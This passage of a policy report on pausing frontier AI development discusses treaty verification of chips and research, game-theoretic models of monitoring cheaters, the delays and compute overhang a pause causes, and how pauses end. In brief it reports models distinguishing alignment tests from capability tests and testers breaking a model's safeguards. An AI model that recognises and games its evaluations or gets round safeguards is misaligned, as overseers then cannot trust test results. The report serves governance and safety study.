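| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Visits and cameras, but no code | Fairly short |
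| Re-running a sample of past work | A data centre that both countries trust | The code behind the work | Probably years |
| A sealed monitor beside each chip | A secure processor and tamper-proof case | A visit to fit it | 2 to 3 years |

A server can locate a chip remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could have a different chip reply while the real one worked elsewhere.

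Slowing the connections between groups of chips would extend the fixed sets of the Compute Pause Button to chips already in use. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a chip answering a customer's question mostly sends out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections only within a group of, say, 128 chips, and cameras would show whether anyone had changed the cables.

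Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if countries need an agreement soon, partly because no inspector has to see secret code. It would interfere with legitimate services that produce images or video, and new training methods could get around it. It is probably weaker now than in 2024, because separate groups of chips can do much of the work in reinforcement learning.

Re-running past jobs gives stronger evidence. A data centre keeps a record of every job, and inspectors repeat some of them on trusted computers and compare the results with the records. If 1 per cent of the records were false and the comparison always exposed a false one, repeating 200 jobs chosen at random would have about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one. Once inspectors have confirmed enough of the work, too few unverified chip-hours remain for a large secret run. The difficulty is finding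 a computer that both governments trust with their most valuable code.

A sealed monitor could record what a chip was doing without sending the code elsewhere. It could also control which other chips the chip communicated with, and destroy the chip if anyone opened the case. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design.

A country might also want to test its rival's models to confirm that they were not improving. It would need to know that it was testing the model actually in use, and the owner would need to know that the testers could not copy it. Some chips already have secure areas that can be restricted to code both sides have approved, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these areas would withstand a determined government.

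Inspectors can often make up for missing technology if a country gives them more access. An agreement reached in a hurry would therefore be intrusive, with foreign officials in data centres, while one prepared years ahead could rely more on devices, such as governance mechanisms built into chips. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on these mechanisms and expected good ones to take another two to five years. If governments began the work now, the mechanisms could be ready for an agreement in 2029, but probably not for one in 2027.

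### Research is harder to check than chips

An idea for a better algorithm leaves almost no trace until somebody tests it, and the test may need very little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the new algorithms behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a secret group could repeat that half without using a monitored data centre. The other half would be easier to detect. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips.

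Scher lists 28 possible verification measures, and which are most useful depends on who is cheating. To detect secret projects, he favours whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He suggests following the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant might also need asylum for their whole family.

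An AI system could read all the code at known organisations, such as today's AI companies, and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. This would keep the companies' secrets private, but inspectors would have to know that the system had been given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that the treaty allows. A group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would gain much less from it without a large cluster. This check does not help if the group also has a large hidden cluster, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

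Researchers are easier to monitor than algorithms, as long as humans do the research. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Interviews and checks on where these people work could reveal a good deal. A repressive government could use the same powers to silence critics or stop harmless research, so the treaty would have to limit those powers carefully.

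Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs a copy of a capable model and some chips but hardly any staff, so there is almost nobody to interview or to inform on it. This is already a serious concern, since METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty when existing models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially, so it could mostly leave companies free to run them. A similar treaty today would probably have to monitor what people asked the models to do, on nearly every chip. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that such monitoring would become harder as models improved, and might become impossible.

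### A model of how long an agreement could last

Gan, an economist, asks how much monitoring two rivals need and whether they would pay for it. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns less as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If the leader slows down without stopping, it is certain to stay ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

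Each country then chooses whether to pause or advance. In the worked example, a country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and it expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from its payoff, and advancing subtracts 0.8.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
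| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never responds | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

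Now suppose they pay for monitoring that uncovers a secret project at some average rate. If the project is discovered within the response window, meaning before it overtakes the honest country, the honest country restarts its programme and both end up with 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would leave the honest country with only 0.6. If the discovery comes too late, the cheat gets 3.2.

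Monitoring must give at least a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, because at that level a cheat's expected payoff is about 2.5, the same as an honest country's. It also can't reduce a country's payoff by more than 1.5, which is all the country gains from pausing instead of racing. An agreement can work only if some amount of monitoring meets both conditions. Even then, both countries might race, since a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too.

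With a response window of w months, deterring cheating requires an average of at least 0.383 ÷ w discoveries a month. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly discovery rate, and the agreement is worth 1.5 to each country, so a country will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, discoveries a month. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

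The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey, because they keep installing chips while the capability gap between their models stays the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that began a secret project after two years would have 16 times as much as at the start of the pause. He also assumes that research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research would run four times as fast. Its learning from the leader's earlier work doesn't speed up in this way, so the catch-up time falls by about half instead of three-quarters.

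| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that neither country would willingly pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from ever starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

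Deterring a country from cheating is easier than catching it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret project would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if each country committed the full 1.5 at the start, when the window is longest, a secret project would escape discovery about half the time. These odds would deter a government that weighs the risks as the model assumes, but not one that is reckless or wrongly believes it can hide.

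### What the result depends on

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The finding that growing computing power shortens the time to respond is more useful and depends on fewer assumptions. It holds as long as a secret project can use the new chips and its research benefits from them.

Whether this ends the agreement depends on what happens when one country overtakes the other. The model treats being overtaken as a lasting strategic loss. But in the same example, a leading country that noticed nothing for the whole 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting, because its research is so much faster. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it would let a country disable its rival's data centres.

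The leader might cheat too. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that response time also shrinks as chips accumulate, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. More evenly matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost no agreement between them could start.

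Governments that fear AI more are not always easier to hold to a pause. The payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries advance, but the scenario behind the model implies 80 per cent. With the higher figure, restarting would at first be so dangerous that an honest country would rather let the other one cheat. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works until month 10.4.

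If both countries agreed to do the same amount of safety research and let each other check it, pausing would become safer and the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The model takes the growth in chips as given, but the draft treaty would let its council limit chip production. If computing power stopped growing, the response window would stop shrinking. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in chips, or a reliable way to switch chips off. The model also leaves out secret improvements in algorithms, which would shorten the window further.

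### What the United States and China have now

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The latest step is a hotline for AI incidents, announced in September 2026.

A hotline is useful when something goes wrong by accident. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate American attack. With a hotline, they could have quickly learned what had happened and what OpenAI was doing about it. Under a treaty, countries could also use the line to exchange complaints and replies within the 36 hours that Scher and colleagues allow.

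But a government chooses what to say over a hotline, and one that was cheating would not disclose it. Neither country has given the other a register of its chips or let the other's inspectors into its data centres, and no agreement between them limits training. The hotline therefore barely raises the chance of discovering a secret project, though it might save a little time after a discovery.

The United States and the Soviet Union also started with a hotline, in 1963. They first limited their long-range missile launchers in 1972, and they didn't sign a nuclear arms treaty with on-site inspections until 1987, 24 years after the hotline. If the United States and China took as long, inspectors would enter their data centres in 2050, ten years after Plan A's pause is due to end.

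Scher and colleagues list hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately. They also recommend finding out where the world's AI chips are and developing hardware that can report what a chip is doing. Either government could begin both without the other's agreement.

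## How much time does a pause buy?

A one-year pause usually delays AI by less than a year, because researchers keep working with help from older models and data centres keep installing chips. The length of a pause is the time between the order to stop and permission to resume. The delay is how much later a given level of capability arrives than it would have without the pause.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an unusually direct measurement of how work shifts to other models when one is restricted. In the week after OpenAI tightened security on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17 per cent, enough to replace about 85 per cent of the lost work. Experiments on weaker models presumably taught the researchers less, so OpenAI lost some progress,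 but much less than the fall in Astra work suggests.

The delay from a pause varies by milestone. After a one-year training halt, the next model arrives about a year late. Later models may be only a few months late if the developer restarts with more chips and better algorithms than it had when it stopped.

### Effective compute and compute overhang

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In an example from METR (2025), a new model uses twice the computation of an old one, and its methods need only half as much computation for the same result, so effective compute has grown fourfold. METR defines the growth between two models as the extra computation a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's methods, given about three months to adapt them.

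Because the gains multiply, counting them in powers of ten lets us add them. A tenfold gain counts as 1, a fourfold gain as about 0.6, and a threefold gain as about 0.5.

A compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up during a pause and allows a fast jump in capability when the pause ends. A developer can save up untested algorithms and training data as well as chips.

### What a waiting period costs

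Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and uses each one to help build the next. If a 14-day wait stopped all progress, each generation would take 104 days, and the rate of progress would fall by about 13 per cent. Waits of 60 and 90 days, the ends of the range Amodei recommends for a law, would cut the rate by 40 and 50 per cent.

But the rule restricts only the newest model, so staff can still design experiments and use the previous model to write code. If research continues at half speed during the wait, the developer loses only half the length of the wait.

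| Wait | All research stops | Research at half speed | Newest model 20% better for research than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days lost, rate down 13% | 7 days lost, rate down 7% | 2 days lost, rate down 3% |
| 60 days | 60 days lost, rate down 40% | 30 days lost, rate down 25% | 10 days lost, rate down 10% |
| 90 days | 90 days lost, rate down 50% | 45 days lost, rate down 33% | 15 days lost, rate down 14% |

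Half speed is probably too pessimistic. If AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, progress without any AI would run at about 62 per cent of the current rate. A waiting period removes only the newest model, so the last column is more realistic, although its 20 per cent figure is invented. The wait delays progress even less if the company would have spent those days testing the model anyway.

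### A one-year training halt

Suppose, as an illustration, that a government stops frontier training for a year, and that effective compute normally grows by 1.1 powers of ten a year, with 0.6 from hardware and 0.5 from algorithms. During the halt, chips keep arriving, but research on algorithms runs at 40 per cent of its usual speed because nobody can test ideas in large training runs.

1. Without the halt, effective compute would have grown by 1.1.
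2. With the halt, the developer restarts with 0.6 from new hardware and 0.2 from new algorithms, or 0.8 in total.
3. The developer is 0.3 behind, which is about 3 months of normal progress.

If hardware growth stops as well, the developer restarts with only the 0.2 gained from algorithms. It is then 0.9 behind, or about 10 months. This delay is permanent because progress resumes at its old rate.

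For a pause of P months, the general formula is

delay = P × [(1 − k) × h + (1 − r) × a] ÷ (h + a)

where h and a are the yearly gains from hardware and algorithms in powers of ten, k is the share of hardware growth that continues during the pause, and r is the share of algorithmic progress that continues.

Customers would get no stronger model during the halt or while the first new training run was under way. The next model could then have about 6 times as much effective compute as the last one.

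### Which input matters most?

Recent estimates of hardware growth are close to the illustrative figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 powers of ten. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in investment and a threefold gain from algorithms. Together they multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10.

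Estimates of algorithmic progress differ much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The safety report gives two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes better data and post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

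MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure, but it measures something slightly different, which is how quickly the compute needed to train a model to an already achieved level of capability falls. This kind of progress helps followers more than it helps the leader, so it is a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move after a pause.

With hardware growing fivefold a year and algorithm research at 40 per cent speed during a one-year halt, the lasting delay would be:

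| Normal yearly gain from algorithms and data | Hardware keeps growing | Hardware growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.2 months | 10.6 months |
| 6-fold | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
| 10-fold | 4.2 months | 9.2 months |
| 50-fold | 5.1 months | 8.6 months |

The growth rate that researchers disagree about most makes the least difference to the delay. Using the highest estimate instead of the lowest changes the delay by about 3 months, while stopping hardware growth adds 3.5 to 8.4 months. The speed of research during the halt matters at least as much. With Epoch AI's tenfold figure and hardware still growing, the delay is 7.1 months if algorithm research stops and 1.4 months if it continues at 80 per cent of its usual speed. A government designing a halt should focus less on past trends than on what developers may do during the halt.

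### Can algorithms improve without large training runs?

Nobody has measured how fast algorithm research would progress during a halt, and its speed would depend on what the halt covers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A ban on only the largest final runs would still allow most of that work, while the pause that Lifland and colleagues propose would stop nearly all of it. In the illustrative example, stopping algorithmic progress completely would increase the delay from about 3 months to 5.5.

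Hardware and algorithmic progress may not be separate, although most growth estimates treat them that way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same result. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the computation. After adding estimates from other research, the team could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

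The team then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI puts it at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together explained 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in powers of ten.

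If that pattern continued, most algorithmic progress would depend on bigger computers. In the illustrative example, 0.44 of the 0.5 from algorithms would depend on hardware. A halt that let hardware grow would then cause a lasting delay of only about 12 days, compared with almost 12 months for one that stopped hardware growth.

Those figures are an extreme case. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the team extended the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic. It also thinks that better data explains much of the progress credited to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that gains are the same at every scale, for lack of data to test this. Developers could fairly easily prepare better data during a training halt, because they can use existing models to write and filter it.

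Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, researchers recommended that developers put most of their extra computation into bigger models and comparatively little into more data. This was wrong, partly because their experiments were small, and other researchers corrected it in 2022. Developers limited to small experiments during a halt would probably make more mistakes like this, and would discover them only after restarting.

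### How much of the research can AI do?

A training halt frees chips, and unless the order forbids it, a company can use them to run AI agents that do research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

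Estimates of how much AI increases human output are large but uncertain. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In July, a post in METR's *Notes* used the amount of code Anthropic's staff were adding to estimate that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

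Overall progress speeds up less, because the slowest steps limit it. If AI made 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and left the other 20 per cent unchanged, the work overall would go only 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as quickly as its models write it. A July report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

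Evidence from outside the companies is weaker. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in public records of algorithmic improvement as late as August, and called this a puzzle. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, and METR's later study of Anthropic's internal data found a large acceleration.

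During a pause, research would probably continue faster than it would have a few years ago, especially if AI agents could use the chips left idle by the pause. A pause meant to slow algorithmic progress as well as training therefore has to limit the computing power available for experiments and research agents. A waiting period for new models would do little to slow this research, because the agents could run on old ones.

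### Two models of a slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines slower growth in computing power rather than a complete stop. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI agent has a 50% success rate at it. In the paper's model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would instead double every 14 months.

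If spending follows OpenAI's projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years late. The delays lengthen with each milestone because growth stays slow, whereas a one-year halt causes a single delay before normal growth resumes.

The model is seriously flawed as a forecast for 2026 because it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms without needing more chips, and assumes the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. If AI labour caused this speed-up, slower growth in computing power would delay progress by less than Whitfill and colleagues found. They also tested the theory on only two families of models, though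 a single trend line fitted both fairly well.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) accounts for AI's contribution to research. Its model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. As in Gan's two-country model, computing power quadruples each year whatever the developer does, and this doubles the speed of research.

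On those assumptions, a developer that pauses for the first 12 months restarts at twice its original speed and completes the 18 months of work in about 11 months, finishing about 5 months late. If the 12-month pause starts in month 10 instead, the developer finishes about 8.5 months late, because less work remains to be done at the higher speed. In both cases, the first model after the pause is a year late.

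Using older models for research delays development much less. Gan finds that a developer would have to use models 21 months old before any milestone slipped by 12 months. The nine-month lag that Lifland and colleagues suggest would therefore delay milestones by well under a year.

### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would create an overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* illustrates this worry with a hypothetical government that bans AI progress for five years and then lifts the ban completely. Developers would immediately train on hardware that had improved for five years, and capabilities would rise extremely quickly until they returned to their old trend. Safety researchers and regulators would have little time to learn from each step.

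*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates two versions of this argument, a stronger one that pausing does harm and a weaker one that it only helps less than it seems to. The calculations above clearly support the weaker claim, since a year's halt may delay development by only three months. The stronger claim needs more evidence. In the illustrative example, the developer restarts with 0.8 powers of ten of extra effective compute, but without the pause it would already have had 1.1. Since the jump leaves the developer below the level it would otherwise have reached, any extra danger would have to come from the suddenness of the jump or from rivals who caught up during the pause.

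Developers may also not return to the old trend. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple scenarios. In the first, a developer catches up completely after a pause, so a one-year pause causes no lasting delay. In the second, it resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so the same pause causes a one-year delay. AI Impacts expects the actual delay to fall between the two, as it does in the worked example.

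The search for overhangs in other technologies found none. This is mildly reassuring, but AI is unusual because companies would have good reason to keep buying the restricted equipment for another purpose, serving customers.

Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting hardware, as the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would allow, but long lead times make this harder. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the largest data centres take years to build (four to five for Meta's Hyperion site), and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Much of the equipment due to arrive during a one-year halt would therefore already be on order or under construction. A limit would have to stop companies from installing it, which would be expensive and leave them less capacity for customers.

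Another reply is that investors would spend less on chips if companies could not train new models. This is more convincing for a long pause than a short one, for the same reason. Demand for chips might also hold up. A researcher whom Reed interviewed expects society to spend years learning to use existing models better, a backlog he calls a "product overhang". He meant this as reassurance that a pause would not stop economic growth, but the same demand would keep companies buying chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year.

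A gradual restart looks like the best way to handle the computing capacity that builds up during a pause. Finke envisages raising a limit on training computation in steps. If the limit started at its pre-pause level and rose no faster than computing power grew before the pause, companies could keep their new chips but could not immediately use them all for training. In the worked example, the lasting delay would be about 10 months, the same as if hardware had stopped growing. The limit would have to stay in force, however, because removing it would let companies use the stored capacity for training.

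Gan shows how a developer could use the spare capacity. Computing power quadruples during a year's delay, so the developer can repeat its original path with one eighth of its chips instead of half. Every milestone then arrives exactly 12 months late, and the developer can use the remaining chips for safety research or to serve customers. An auditor would have to confirm that the developer kept to the smaller share, and its executives would face great commercial pressure to exceed it.

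### What is the extra time for?

Amodei argues that slowing down would be worthwhile now, unlike in 2023, because researchers could spend an extra year or two studying current models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. He also wants time for public debate about how society uses the technology.

Amodei is asking for a year or two of delay, which may require a much longer pause. In the illustrative example, a lasting delay of 12 months requires a halt of 44 months if hardware keeps growing, or about 15 months if it doesn't. Amodei favours slowing development over halting it, but a slowdown would also have to last long enough to add up to that delay.

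Researchers' work during the pause could matter as much as the delay. In Gan's model, safety research produces knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous. The table applies his formula to a 12-month pause.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Later danger removed by that year's learning | If safety research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Everything serves customers | 40% | 23% |
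| Safety research keeps its usual 5% share | 64% | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the 50% share freed by capability research | 89% | 67% |

The first row is not zero because staff learn something from watching models in use, even when every chip serves customers. The percentages are illustrative. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's guesses that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe and that good regulation could cut this to 40 per cent. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan describes Amodei's argument as a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can rely on. Still, the table shows a drawback of Lifland and colleagues' all-customer pause, which is that it stops much of the work that would make the extra time valuable.

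Some critics doubt that studying today's models will be enough. The researcher whom Reed interviewed argues that such experiments can only approximate superintelligence "from below", and that alignment researchers inside AI companies face diminishing returns. He would put more effort into theory. A November post in METR's *Notes* also reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the situation looks fake. Experiments can still be useful, and learning to test models that recognise tests would itself be a good use of the time. But both points suggest that a year of research might improve safety less than Amodei hopes.

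A pause also has a downside, because people now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only these people's interests and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best course is to move quickly to the threshold of very capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that the best delay is short if safety research advances very fast, because the danger soon falls anyway, and also if it advances very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense only when the rate of progress is between these extremes. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a longer wait, since extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths caused by delay.

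The benefit of a pause also depends on other developers. In Gan's two-country model, a 24-month pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the other country goes on to reach the same level with weaker precautions, the chance is still 79 per cent.

There is a fairly good case for pausing late, because the models are then more informative to study and, by the calculation above, more of the delay lasts. But Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months of his 18-month takeoff, so a late pause could come after a catastrophe. METR's study at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks. If a regulator waited for a similar study after the final acceleration had begun, most of those three months would pass before it could order a halt.

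## How does a pause end, and what have other fields' pauses shown?

A pause can end on a fixed date, when a developer passes a test, when an official approves, or when the parties do not vote to renew it. Some designs combine these conditions. A final order under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, would expire after 90 days unless the commerce secretary renewed it, and earlier if the company met the order's criteria. All of these designs face difficulty when a review reaches no clear conclusion, which is common with frontier models. Whether the pause then continues or ends depends on the default.

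### Who bears the burden when the evidence is unclear

Suppose a regulator and a developer meet every 90 days to review a paused model, and the evidence is so mixed that whichever side has the burden of proof has a 30 per cent chance of meeting it each time. If the pause lapses unless renewed, the regulator must succeed three times in a row for it to last a year, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. If the pause continues until the developer wins approval, it lasts a year when the developer fails all three times, which happens about 34 per cent of the time. With the same model and the same evidence, a year-long pause is almost 13 times as likely under the second rule.

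The default also affects how developers and officials behave during a pause. A developer waiting for a pause to lapse gains by being slow with its evidence, while one that needs approval has reason to hurry. But if officials can keep a project stopped by doing nothing, they may put off the review or demand concessions that have little to do with the danger, as the Commerce Department arguably did before it lifted its June order against Anthropic. An automatic lapse therefore suits an emergency order based on little evidence. A pause until approval makes more sense when a mistaken restart could do irreversible harm.

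When several countries share a pause, the voting rule also affects when it ends. Finke imagines an agreement among 33 countries, the NATO members and China. If extending the pause required a unanimous vote, and each country independently had a 98 per cent chance of supporting it, the vote would succeed only about half the time. If ending the pause required a unanimous vote, a single country could keep it going.

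| Way of ending | If the evidence stays unclear | Whom this favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Work resumes | Developer | The date has no connection with the danger |
| Test passed | Work stays stopped | Regulator | The developer can prepare for the test without becoming safer |
| Official's approval | Work stays stopped | Regulator | The official can delay or ask for too much |
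| Vote to renew | Work resumes if the vote fails | Whoever wants to restart | A few parties may be able to end the pause for everyone |

### Matching the exit to the purpose

Treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause that has succeeded. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

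Finke judges possible exit conditions by four standards, in descending order of importance. The condition should accurately reflect whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it with as little effort as possible. It should leave governments enough control over their own affairs that they will sign and stay. Everyone should be able to tell when the parties have met it, and it should preferably have worked in earlier treaties.

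| Exit condition | Accuracy | National control | Ease of checking | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
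| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The "medium" accuracy rating for a period without incidents seems generous. Finke concedes that a lack of incidents under restrictions may reveal little about what would happen without them. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also deliberately cause an incident.

Progress in safety and readiness is the only exit condition that scores high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. In a later challenge open to anyone, several people did so within five days. If passing the first trial had been the exit condition, the pause would have ended while the safeguards could still be broken.

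Finke's argument seems to imply that pauses with different purposes should end in different ways, though Finke doesn't pair each purpose with an exit. A pause to repair a known fault can end with a test of the repair. One that gives officials time to write rules can end when the rules take effect. If the purpose is to let schools and employers adjust, a fixed date may be enough. A pause that waits for researchers to solve alignment can't sensibly have a fixed date, because nobody can predict when they will succeed. With a date, developers would spend the last months preparing to restart, and might resume with models no safer than before.

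Countries may also accept the same limit for different reasons. One might fear rogue AI, another engineered pandemics and a third mass unemployment. If an expert council lifted the limit once the risk of extinction was low, it would be ignoring the third country's concern. If the council also waited for a solution to unemployment, the first country might lose patience and leave.

The draft treaty against artificial superintelligence (ASI) has conditions for ending the pause that fit its purpose fairly well. According to Finke, Scher and colleagues, ending it would require an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", strong controls on misuse and the spread of the technology, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Such a consensus would presumably require a long record of success in alignment research. But the treaty would ban training the stronger models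 on which researchers would most want to test their methods. They could study existing models, but they wouldn't know whether the results would carry over to stronger ones. The pause could therefore last for decades even if the research went well.

Finke recommends a shorter agreement of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The other members would then have some time to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

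This plan borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose the limit first and leave only the terms for ending it to be settled later. The weakness is that the agreement ends by default, so a country that wanted to restart could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of only some signatories might be enough, which would help as long as that country was not one of them.

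### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

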